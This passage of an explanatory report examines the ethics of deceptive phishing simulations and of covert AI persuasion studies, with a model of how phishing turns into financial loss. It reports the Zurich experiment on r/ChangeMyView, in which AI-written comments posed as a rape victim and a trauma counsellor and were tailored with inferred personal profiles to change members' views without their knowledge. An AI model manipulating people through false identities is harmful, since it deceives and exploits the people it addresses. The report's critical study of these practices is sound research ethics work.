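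To compare two versions of a model, the developer should keep the target, judge and settings the same, and report refusals separately from success. A rise in the total score could mean the new version is more persuasive or only that it refuses less often. If the ranking reverses with a second simulated target, the developer needs to test both versions on people.

None of the simulated targets described here can measure how often people would comply. When OpenAI published its MakeMePay results, it wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real influence also depends on personalisation, distribution at scale and repeated contact.

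## Evidence and argument on the ethics of deceiving employees

Researchers and employers have sent fake phishing emails to people who never agreed to take part, to find out how often people comply. Their reasons for doing this are easier to judge alongside the recipients' reactions.

### An experiment on students

In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) describe an early experiment at Indiana University. They collected lists of friends from public social network pages, then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group got the same email from an invented person with a university address. The link led to an imitation login page. The university's system checked each password entered there so that the researchers could count the valid ones without storing any passwords.

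Of the 487 students whose message appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) in the control group. Both groups got the same message, so this comparison is cleaner than most comparisons of AI and human phishing. The 72% may not apply to students in general, though, because the researchers chose people partly for how much they had published about themselves.

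Afterwards, the researchers emailed all 1,731 people involved to explain the experiment and opened an anonymous blog for comments. They had used the addresses of 810 of these people as false senders. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, and seven people asked to leave the study. Most of the 440 blog posts were supportive, according to the final version of *Social Phishing*, but some participants wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted.

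Jagatic and colleagues consider 30 complaints a small number, at 1.7% of the 1,731 people involved. But many of those people had ignored the email. About 500 students entered a password, including some from a third group whose emails contained a mistake. If all the complaints came from these students, about 6% of them complained. Others may have been too embarrassed to complain. Nobody who posted on the blog admitted to falling for the email, and the researchers concluded that surveys probably underestimate how often phishing succeeds. The number of complaints may underestimate distress for the same reason.

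Some of the people falsely shown as senders thought they had a computer virus and may have changed their passwords unnecessarily. The researchers also acknowledge that running the experiment near the end of the semester may have made it more stressful.

One part of the deception seems hard to defend because the researchers didn't need it to compare friends with strangers. After students entered a password, they saw a false message that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. This let the researchers count people who stayed fooled, some of whom entered their passwords more than 80 times.

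### When researchers may skip consent

The university's ethics committee waived consent because warning the students would have changed the result. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to ethics in computer research, sets out the four conditions under which US federal rules allow such a waiver. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants must get more information afterwards where appropriate.

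A risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A harmless simulated phishing email doesn't meet this standard just because it seems to add little to the phishing emails most people already receive. Daily life also includes criminals who empty bank accounts, and nobody thinks researchers may do that. Being tricked by one's own university or employer is also different from being tricked by a stranger. A fairer comparison would be with the worry or disappointment that honest emails from the same sender cause.

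The claim that such research is impracticable with consent is also questionable. *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from the internet research centre CAIDA, suggests that people who know they are being studied for the next hour will probably change their behaviour, but may not do so over a whole year. Suppose a hospital tells its staff in January that test emails may arrive at any time that year, and lets anyone opt out. If 10% opt out, and they would have clicked 20% of the time while everyone else clicks 10% of the time, the hospital will measure a click rate of 10% when the true rate is 11%. The choice of lure usually changes the click rate by far more than one percentage point.

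University ethics boards may also ask what people would have agreed to. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* requires that deception not expose participants to more risk than they would have accepted if fully informed. The Indiana researchers couldn't infer this from the seven withdrawals, because students who didn't withdraw after the experiment might still have declined to volunteer for it. The researchers could have described the plan to a separate group of students and asked whether those students would take part.

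*The Menlo Report* bases its advice on four principles. Respect for persons covers consent, and applies to people who are affected but not targeted, such as people impersonated as senders. Beneficence means weighing the probable harm to participants against the benefit to society, not to the researcher. Justice concerns who bears the burden, so an organisation would need a good reason to test its cleaners and nurses but not its directors. Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to check the law, be open about their methods and answer for their actions.

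These principles apply to research. A company that tests its own staff for training purposes usually doesn't need an ethics board's approval, even if it sends the same email a university researcher would.

### Telling people afterwards

In a 2007 paper that CAIDA quotes at length, Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson doubted whether researchers should always debrief people after a realistic phishing study. They argued that people have no absolute right to know the truth, and that the fake email itself does no harm if the researchers protect any information they collect. Learning about the deception might then be the only thing that hurts participants.

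Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz had already run a study on this basis, imitating phishing attacks on eBay customers (*Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*). According to the 2006 news report *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought*, they estimated that up to 14% of targets might respond to one attack. The ethics committee approved the study without debriefing, which it judged the only step that could harm participants.

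The CAIDA post objects that the argument defeats itself, because it uses people's anger at being deceived as a reason to deceive them completely. Skipping the debriefing also removes most of the evidence that could prove the researchers wrong. The complaints at Indiana came after students learned what had happened. If nobody had told them, there would have been fewer complaints, but the people falsely shown as senders might have kept looking for a virus.

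Finn and Jakobsson's argument is most convincing for an email that people delete and forget. It doesn't work for one that leaves someone expecting money or fearing an illness, because that person needs to know the truth. Finn later supported stricter conditions. In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), David Resnik and Finn argued that such studies can be ethical if, among other things, researchers let people opt out beforehand and debrief them afterwards.

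An employer could debrief staff without telling anyone individually that they had failed. Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm, in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, mention organisations that explained the exercise and its results at staff meetings, where people could ask questions. An employer that debriefed staff only in this way would lose the chance to show a training page straight after the click.

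### A false bonus and a false Ebola case

On 14 December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent hundreds of employees a phishing test that promised a one-time holiday bonus of $650 and asked them to fill in their details by that Friday. Two days later, it emailed about 500 of them to say that they had failed and had to retake a security course. The Copper Courier (2020), a news outlet in Arizona, first reported the test after three employees forwarded the emails. GoDaddy had reported record customer growth that year, but had also laid off or reassigned hundreds of people during the pandemic. In a statement carried by NDTV, the company apologised to staff who had found the test insensitive, and said that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today".

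Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company, had made a similar mistake three months earlier with an email about bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. Danielle Ohl, one of its reporters, called the cruelty "stunning", and the company apologised.

On 18 August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent its staff, faculty and student employees an email with the subject "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". The email falsely claimed that an employee had caught the virus on a visit to South Africa. The same day, the campus health centre had to assure people that there was no Ebola on campus in a notice titled *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024).

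Alicia Riley, a sociologist at the university who studies deaths from infectious disease, told the local news site Lookout that she at first believed the email. She then became suspicious, checked with colleagues and reported it. The reply began with "Good news" because she had correctly identified a simulated phishing email. Riley wrote back that the topic was irresponsible and that blaming South Africa added to misinformation and racism about outbreaks. The next day the university's security chief, Brian Hall, apologised for causing "unnecessary panic" and for possibly undermining trust in public health messages. Hughey (2024) told staff in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the simulation was based on a real incident and that the security team was reviewing its processes.

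The security team would count Riley as a success, since she reported the email. An employer who looks for distress only among people who clicked will miss people like her. The email could also have caused harm after everyone knew it was false, by making some staff slower to believe a real emergency alert.

Both organisations had good reason to worry about phishing. A data breach at GoDaddy had affected 28,000 customers, and a real phishing campaign described in UC Santa Cruz's *Security Alert* compromised more than 300 accounts. News outlets report the exercises that go wrong, so these cases don't show how often ordinary ones upset staff.

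### Measuring stress and confidence

*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of a more ordinary exercise. A manufacturer with over 16,000 employees sent each of them one of three fake emails without warning. In total, 4,520 people clicked and 3,034 used the report button. Both groups immediately received an invitation to a short questionnaire, which 408 people completed, and 21 employees also gave interviews.

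People who clicked said they felt significantly more stressed, and significantly less confident in their ability to deal with phishing, than those who reported the email. Earlier research links this confidence, which psychologists call self-efficacy, to safer behaviour. Both groups generally saw the exercise as positive and effective, though some people described negative feelings about it.

The difference in stress may not all come from failing the test. People who are already under pressure may be more likely to click, and the researchers couldn't measure anyone's stress beforehand. They did ask how stressed people felt on an average day and whether they felt more stressed than before the email. The answers help, but people may not remember accurately a minute after an unpleasant surprise. The people who reported the email had also just read a message congratulating them, so some of the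 difference may come from the praise making them feel better.

Lower confidence is not always bad either, because someone who has just clicked on a fake email has learned that they can be fooled. In *Phishing in Organizations*, some staff felt safer after seeing a training page, and staff with training clicked slightly more than those without it. Lower confidence would do harm if people stopped trying to recognise phishing, but a questionnaire completed straight after the click can't show whether they did.

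Only 5.4% of those invited answered. People who were badly upset may have closed the page at once or been especially keen to complain. The study also excluded the more than 8,000 employees who neither clicked nor reported. The result is good evidence that clickers felt worse than reporters, but it doesn't show how much stress the exercise caused across the company.

Other evidence is mostly descriptive. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review, cites research by Caputo and others in which most employees felt shocked, surprised or even angry at themselves after a debriefing. The review suggests that reprimands could turn this anger against the employer and make people afraid to report phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* cites earlier studies in which employees felt judged or shamed. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) note that organisations in the EU have halted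 simulations after a backlash over deceptive emails. None of this shows how much trust an employer typically loses, or for how long. An organisation could measure this by surveying staff about trust before and after an exercise, and comparing departments that received the fake emails with departments that hadn't yet received any.

### The dispute over routine exercises

Volkamer and colleagues make the fullest case against routine exercises. They argue that an organisation running them attacks its own staff and gives them an impossible task, because nobody can reliably tell a realistic simulation from a real attack. This makes punishment especially damaging. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for clicking on a test email, a colleague who clicks on a real one has a reason not to report it, which leaves the security team less time to contain the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre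 also advises organisations not to punish staff who struggle to recognise phishing, since people who fear reprisals may not report their mistakes.

The exercises can also weaken security directly. An organisation may have to add exceptions to its spam filter to let the fake emails through, and criminals could exploit those exceptions. A criminal can also pose as the organiser and offer staff a link to their test results. Some employees click on every fake email in protest, so the click rate no longer measures whether they were fooled.

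In *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023) followed a company with over 30,000 employees as it chose a supplier of phishing simulations and prepared to use them. Staff time alone cost at least €50,000 before the first simulated email went out. The company had abandoned an earlier attempt during testing because reports and questions from employees overwhelmed its service desk.

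€50,000 for 30,000 employees is less than €2 each, which is a weak objection by itself. The time employees later spend on test emails is probably the larger loss. If each person spends two minutes a month on them, the company loses 1,000 working hours every month.

Volkamer and colleagues conclude that the costs "clearly outweigh" the benefits, and recommend better technical protection, other kinds of awareness training and a better reporting process. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they didn't measure the loss of trust or productivity. Angela Sasse co-wrote their paper, *Simulated Stress* and the cost study, so these don't come from three independent groups of critics. Still, *Simulated Stress* reports staff's favourable opinions as clearly as their stress.

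Supporters of the exercises also have some good arguments. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, lists the main ones: the exercises reveal which attacks people are susceptible to, and give them feedback and training at a useful moment. Questionnaires cannot measure what people do when they are busy at work. The exercises also let employees practise reporting.

Some of these benefits don't require deception. The hospital could announce that a clearly labelled test email will arrive at ten o'clock and ask everyone to press the report button. That would teach people where the button is and test whether the help desk can cope, though it wouldn't teach them to recognise phishing. The long-run studies also suggest that the training benefit of the usual deceptive exercise is small. An employer could reasonably decide that a small benefit justifies a small burden, such as an occasional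 dull email about a parcel, but it wouldn't justify the Ebola email.

### Contracts and works councils

*The Menlo Report* describes consent as informed and voluntary, with the freedom to withdraw without negative consequences. Employers may argue that staff accepted security tests when they signed their contracts, but an employee who signed a general security policy three years ago has probably never thought about fake emails, and may be able to refuse them only by leaving the job. Consent for one purpose also doesn't cover another, so an employee who agrees to training has not agreed to appear in a published study.

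A contract can still give the employer authority to do some things without each employee's consent. Employers run fire drills this way, and few people object. This authority is limited to what the job reasonably requires. It may cover a simulated phishing email about a delayed parcel, but a contract that mentions security training gives staff no reason to expect a false promise of money or a false report of a deadly disease.

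A works council, which employees elect, has a better claim to speak for staff than their employer does. Volkamer and colleagues explain that organisations in Germany have to consult the council about any measure that covertly assesses staff. The council can bargain for conditions that no individual employee could obtain, such as a ban on individual results, a ban on punishment, or a list of forbidden topics.

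The council's agreement is not the consent of each employee. Some staff may have voted for other candidates, and the council can't know that an employee has a sick child and will react badly to a fake email from a hospital. *The Menlo Report* allows representatives to consent for others in some minimal-risk research, but mainly where asking each person is impractical. At TU Braunschweig, the staff council's approval made the compulsory exercise legitimate as a workplace rule, but the staff were not volunteers. In *Simulated Stress*, the works council approved the data collection, and each employee could still decline the questionnaire.

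### Cruel lures

GoDaddy and UC Santa Cruz both pointed out that real criminals send emails like the ones in their tests. This is a serious argument because people may need practice at noticing phishing when they are frightened or excited. Criminals will reach them in that state, and calm advice may not help much then.

A simulated phishing email can be hard to spot without being cruel. In earlier exercises, a supervisor's request and an email about vacation policy each fooled more than a fifth of recipients. A security team that wants a hard test can use ordinary work matters like these. To warn staff about fake bonuses or fake outbreaks, it can show them a real example and explain it.

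A simulated attack is also more likely to reach employees than a real one, because the security team makes sure that its own email gets past the filters. If the cruel lure goes to 5,000 people and frightens a fifth of them, the team has frightened 1,000 people to reduce the risk of an attack that may never come. To justify this, the team would need evidence that a cruel lure teaches people much more than a mild one, and none of the studies described here has compared the two.

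What the organisation would do with the results also matters. Suppose 20% of staff click on a fake invoice and 35% on a fake bonus. The security team would probably recommend the same filters and the same second proof of identity in both cases, so the 15-point difference wouldn't change any decision.

### Whether a doubtful measurement can justify deception

Researchers usually justify deception by the knowledge it produces. If a study can't produce that knowledge, it has deceived its participants for nothing, however mild the deception was. Doubts about whether a click rate is informative therefore also call into question whether it was right to deceive employees to collect it.

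Whether a measurement justifies deceiving employees depends on its purpose. Wanting a click rate for the annual report is little justification, while testing a training course in a randomised trial is a stronger one. An ethics board or works council should ask which decision depends on the result and whether the planned exercise could settle it.

Sample size also matters to the ethics of deceiving employees. Suppose a course would cut the click rate from 20% to 15%. A researcher needs about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 in each group, the chance is about 15%. The smaller study deceives 200 people instead of 1,800, but it will most likely fail to show whether the course works, and someone else will then deceive another group to find out.

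Researchers can also deceive more people than they need to. The Indiana researchers found a gap so large, 72% to 16%, that they would almost certainly have seen it after emailing 30 students in each group. They couldn't have known this beforehand, and they also wanted to compare men with women and students of different subjects. But they could have sent the emails in stages and decided after each stage whether the remaining questions were worth deceiving more students.

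Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe ethics and accuracy as contradictory requirements in phishing experiments. In their view, an experiment is accurate only if there is reason to think its success rate is neither too high nor too low, and protecting participants can push the rate away from that of a real attack. Many decisions don't need that much accuracy. As the CAIDA post points out, even a conservative estimate can persuade policymakers that phishing is a serious problem. The 10% click rate among the forewarned staff at TU Braunschweig, for example, is enough to justify better protection for passwords.

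The same reasoning applies to an AI developer who is deciding how much to hide from participants. If a model persuades 20% more people than a leaflet even when participants know it may have a hidden goal, the developer has reason to act on that result and doesn't need to deceive anyone. If the model persuades no more people than the leaflet, the result is harder to interpret because the warning may have protected participants, which strengthens the case for a second study that conceals the goal.

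## Consent and deception in studies of AI persuasion

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point called a delta to anyone whose reply changes their mind. The members who got the AI's replies did not know that they were in a study or that an AI had written the replies.

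### The experiment and its results

The researchers described their method in an unsigned abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three AI systems. The first read only the post. The second also received the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which a separate model had guessed from the member's earlier posts. The third had extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

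| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details about the member | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI that read only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left out any that were later deleted, so the AI results cover 478. About 70 of those 478 comments, or 15%, received a delta. If none of the comments on deleted posts received one, the rate across all 1,061 would be 7%. That is more than twice the human rate, though the researchers don't report whether they also left deleted posts out of the human figure.

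The profiling was one of the most intrusive parts of the study, but the personal details made no clear difference. If the groups were equal in size, the interval for their effect runs from a decrease of about 7 points to an increase of about 10.

The AI also invented life stories. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list comments in which it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, and 42.9% claimed some personal or professional identity. This weakens the comparison with human members, because someone who has never been a trauma counsellor has to argue without that credential or lie. The AI's success rates therefore reflect both its arguments and its false credentials.

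### How the university, the moderators and Reddit responded

According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the university told the news site 404 Media that the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The researchers told participants nothing beforehand and later admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" in their original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

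The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum on 26 April. They wrote that the researchers had not asked them in advance and that "if they had, we would have declined". The university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator. It also called the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings.

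Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. In early May the researchers apologised and promised not to repeat the experiment, according to an interview in Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025). They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

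Reddit did not know about the study, but its systems caught many of the accounts. The researchers said that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). A success rate per comment doesn't account for this detection, which a real influence campaign would also face.

### Whether the secrecy was necessary

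The researchers argued that "consent-based experiments lack ecological validity", because people who have consented can't show how they would behave if they didn't know someone was trying to persuade them. Malicious actors would not ask for consent. But the researchers hid three things, each of which needs its own justification: that an AI wrote the comments, that the comments were part of a study, and that the life stories were false.

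Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how disclosing some of this information affects persuasion. In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults chatted with an AI that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who got no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and the order to conceal that aim.

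The Zurich researchers were therefore probably right that revealing the purpose would have changed their result. It is less clear whether an AI label alone would have changed it. In the chatbot experiment, 98% to 99% of every group, including those shown no label, knew they had talked to an AI, so participants learned little from the label. On Reddit, members assumed they were arguing with people, and a label might have put many of them off.

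The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. That method is far less intrusive, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. The moderators' claim that the experiment "demonstrates nothing new" is therefore too strong.

Their objection about harm to the forum is more convincing. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't. Individual members' consent would not fully answer this objection, because the comments are public and affect everyone who reads the discussion.

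The validity argument also doesn't justify the invented identities. An unlabelled AI that made only honest arguments would have tested unsuspecting people too. This version might have understated the danger, since a malicious actor would lie. But it would have measured the effect of the AI's arguments separately from its false identities, and nobody would have confided in an invented rape victim.

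### Compared with a phishing exercise

*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest phishing experiment. Its participants, 10,929 staff of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, learned only afterwards that they had been in an experiment.

| | Ministry | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the people tested | Their employer | Disputed |
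| Notice | Security advice on the intranet; staff council informed | None |
| Benefit | Practice at recognising phishing | The counterarguments they had asked for, but not from a person |
| Correction | An email to everyone the next day | A public post by the moderators, up to about five months later |

Employees can complain to an employer that has a duty towards them. Members of the forum had no such relationship with the researchers, and the university refused to release the researchers' names. The university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that she first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals. Researchers should agree on who is responsible before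 they contact anyone.

The benefit is small in both cases. The researchers called this "an ethical scenario" because forum members wanted someone to challenge their views, but the forum's rules entitled those members to a human opponent.

Phishing exercises are much better at correcting the deception, usually by showing a training page straight after the click, as in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*. On Reddit, the moderators left the AI's comments up so that members could reread them. Reddit later removed the comments but allowed the moderators to release an archive. Without an archive, members who had changed their minds could not have checked which claims were invented.

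### Telling people part of the truth

Participants can agree in advance to possible deception without knowing when it will happen. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants, asks people when they sign up whether they would take part in studies that may deceive them. According to *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, 87% agree, often months before a given study, so they are unlikely to be thinking about deception when they take part. Researchers still have to reveal the deception afterwards. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes a study that also used this question to select participants, because it told some of them that a chatbot was human.

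The results are less valid because the other 13% never take part. If a model persuades 20% of those who agree but would persuade only 10% of those who refuse, the study would report 20%, when the rate for the whole panel is 18.7%. This error is small. The consent is also vague, since someone who agrees to be deceived may accept a harmless trick in a game but not a week of false friendship.

A more recent warning protects people better but changes their behaviour more. The ministry experiment gives some idea of how much. In it, Baillon and colleagues randomly assigned whole work units to four groups. One group received three emails about recognising and handling phishing, the last of them 12 days before the test. Another received a fake phishing email 40 days before the test, with an explanation the same day. A third received both, and a control group received neither.

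In the control group, about a third of staff clicked on the test email and 22% gave away their password. The information lowered the click rate by 7 percentage points and the password rate by 6. The earlier fake email lowered them by 9 and 8 points, and combining the two worked little better than the fake email alone. A researcher who gave everyone such information before a test would measure a password rate of about 16% instead of 22%. A bare notice that a test may come at some point could have a smaller effect because it teaches nothing, or a larger one because staff would expect a test.

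The effect of the earlier fake email is another reason to doubt whether AI studies should reuse participants. However, the ministry's second email resembled its first, so staff may have learned to recognise only that kind of email.

AI studies usually compromise by hiding only their purpose. In the consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the researchers say they will not describe every detail in advance, to keep the results valid. Participants know they are talking to an AI and learn about its hidden incentive at the end. Revealing the aim halved the effect in the chatbot experiment, which may be why researchers choose this compromise. It remains unknown how much simply knowing they are in a study changes people's behaviour.

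Partial disclosure is also possible on a public forum. For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers identified their Reddit accounts as research bots in the account profiles but not in each post. They acknowledge that some members may not have realised the accounts were bots, and they recommend clearer labels in future. A notice like this has little effect on the results mainly because few people read it, which also means it gives forum members little protection.

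*Outer Limits* (2026) describes a way to alter what participants see on Reddit in their own browsers without changing what other members see. But people who install research software may differ from ordinary members, and researchers still have to decide what to tell participants.

A representative body can also consent to a study without alerting everyone in it. At the ministry, the researchers informed the staff council but did not ask for its consent. A third of the control group still clicked, so informing the council didn't put most staff on their guard. On Reddit, the nearest equivalent is the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. The main drawback is selection bias, because if only forums that tolerate AI agree to take part, the results may not apply to the others. The Zurich researchers would have been refused, but researchers should treat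 a refusal as an answer from the people affected rather than as a technical obstacle.

### Correcting false beliefs

Telling participants that an AI misled them may not be enough to undo the false belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories. The consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone who heard these arguments had to complete a structured correction before leaving. In the quiz experiments described earlier, the researchers told participants the correct answers and whether the persuader was human.

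Correcting a false belief after the final question does not reduce the study's validity, but it stops researchers from measuring how long the uncorrected belief would last. Researchers should also check that the correction works. Suppose belief in a false claim rises from 40 to 52 points during a conversation and falls to 44 after the correction, while a control group stays at 40. A third of the effect remains, and the researchers owe these participants more than a standard debriefing page. Checking again some weeks later would show whether the false belief returns.

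Fictional topics reduce this risk. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI played down experts' estimates of flood risk in an invented city. The researchers never told participants about the AI's instructions, arguing that no real belief was at stake. This is only partly convincing, because a participant could come away thinking that experts generally exaggerate flood risks. Fictional topics also make a study's results less valid, since nobody has a settled opinion about an invented city.

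### Profiling and vulnerable people

The Zurich researchers inferred sensitive facts, such as ethnicity and politics, from posts that people had written for other purposes. They also falsely told the profiling model that these people had given informed consent. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about possible breaches of the law. Evaluators can avoid this by asking volunteers for the facts, although a real manipulator may have less accurate information.

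Researchers can't protect vulnerable participants if they don't know who is taking part. The Zurich team had no way to keep children or trauma survivors out of a discussion with an AI posing as a rape victim. A panel study can exclude people under 18 and let participants stop. But if it also excludes people who are lonely, ill or in debt, it may leave out those a fraudster would find easiest to manipulate. Its result would then underestimate the effect on them, and evaluators should say so instead of running a riskier test to measure it.

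### Limits on publication

The moderators didn't want the Zurich results published because they thought publication would encourage others to experiment on communities without asking. This argument is somewhat persuasive for academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but less so for companies, which can run such experiments without publishing anything. The decision not to publish also didn't keep the results secret, since Retraction Watch still links to a copy of the abstract. It mainly kept reviewers from checking the analysis, including the researchers' exclusion of 583 posts.

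Working instructions, a trained model or a set of personal profiles could save fraudsters a lot of effort, while a success rate is of little use to them. Researchers can publish the design, sample and results, and share the rest only with reviewers and other researchers who need it. Fewer people can then repeat the study, which is a loss when a result is surprising. Jaidka and Ahmed did release their labelled set of comments, which were already public, and argue that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk.

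### Guidance since the experiment

The Zurich ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), called on ethics boards and journals to be extra vigilant about AI experiments. It also pointed researchers to existing guidance, including a policy for researchers from r/AskHistorians, another Reddit forum. Such a policy lets a community set its conditions before any particular study is planned. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities and disclosure of AI authorship, and to ban AI from impersonating people in forums for debate.

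Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure rules for persuasive AI should also cover its purpose. An AI label probably reduces a study's validity only slightly when participants already expect a chatbot, while disclosing the purpose reduces it much more.

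## Records of real fraud and the step from test results to harm

Researchers have to stop a persuasion test before anyone is seriously harmed. To estimate harm from a test's success rate, they need other evidence, such as fraud complaints, data breach investigations and estimates of what criminals earn.

### From an email to a loss

In a phishing campaign, the victims' total loss is roughly

L = N × D × O × C × P × F × M.

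N is the number of emails sent, and D, O and C are the shares delivered, opened and clicked, as in the earlier formula for the click rate. P is the share of clickers who enter a password or make a payment, F is the share of those cases in which later defences fail, and M is the average loss per case. A phishing simulation measures only O, C and P. The organisers usually exempt their emails from the spam filter, so D is close to 1. Nobody loses money, so F and M remain unknown.

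The table shows three invented campaigns. In the first, half of recipients open the email and 40% of those who click enter a password, which is close to what Bethany and colleagues found at a large university. The other numbers are assumptions.

| | Ordinary emails | More persuasive emails | Cheaper emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Delivered | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 100,000 (10%) |
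| Opened | 10,000 (50%) | 10,000 (50%) | 50,000 (50%) |
| Clicked | 1,000 (10%) | 3,000 (30%) | 5,000 (10%) |
| Entered a password | 400 (40%) | 750 (25%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Later defences failed | 40 (10%) | 60 (8%) | 200 (10%) |
| Loss at $5,000 per case | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the second campaign the click rate triples, but losses rise by only half. The extra clickers are harder to convince, so a smaller share of them enter a password. More people also notice the false login page and report it, so security teams can block it sooner. But if the better emails also led half of the clickers to trust the login page and enter a password, and defences failed as often as before, losses would reach $750,000.

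The emails in the third campaign are no more persuasive than the ordinary ones, and filters catch more of them. Losses are still five times as high because the criminal sends ten times as many emails. A persuasion test would show no difference between the first campaign and the third.

Greater persuasiveness also adds little when a criminal has many targets and needs only one success. Suppose a criminal needs one password to get into a company. If they send 200 emails, each with a 1% chance of getting a password, they have an 87% chance of getting in. Tripling the success rate to 3% raises that to nearly 100%, a relative increase of about 15%. With only 20 emails, the chance would rise from 18% to 46%. The proportional gain from a more persuasive model is therefore largest when the criminal has few targets, such as a handful of executives.

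### Filters and second proofs of identity

A stolen password is often useless by itself. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* states that the strongest kind of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, can stop over 99% of attacks by someone who has the correct password. F can still be well above 1% if some accounts lack this protection. If 10% of an organisation's accounts lack it, a thief with a random set of the organisation's passwords can get into about 11% of the accounts those passwords belong to.

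Many organisations use weaker kinds of multi-factor authentication, which criminals have found ways to bypass. Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for criminals, intercepted victims' passwords and the tokens that keep users signed in. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports that Tycoon2FA sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month, and links it to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. If it sent 30 million emails a month for two and a half years, it sent about 9,000 for each organisation it compromised. This crude estimate suggests that the success rate per email sent can be far below a click rate of 10% or 54%.

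AI may also improve the filters. Heiding and colleagues asked models to identify phishing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of 381 emails, with no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable in an ordinary inbox. Claude flagged all 51 AI-written emails aimed at real people, while GPT-4o flagged 15% of them. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model.

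### What a criminal gains from speed

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what phishing pays. In their model, the profit per hour is

(m × p × q − k) ÷ t − w.

Here m is the payoff from a successful attack, p is the click rate, q is the chance that a click leads to money, k is the fixed cost of an email, t is the hours spent on it, and w is the hourly wage the criminal could earn elsewhere. They set m at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q in phishing research, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which could be quite different from a criminal's: 0.6% (low), 2.35% (middle) and 7.9% (high).

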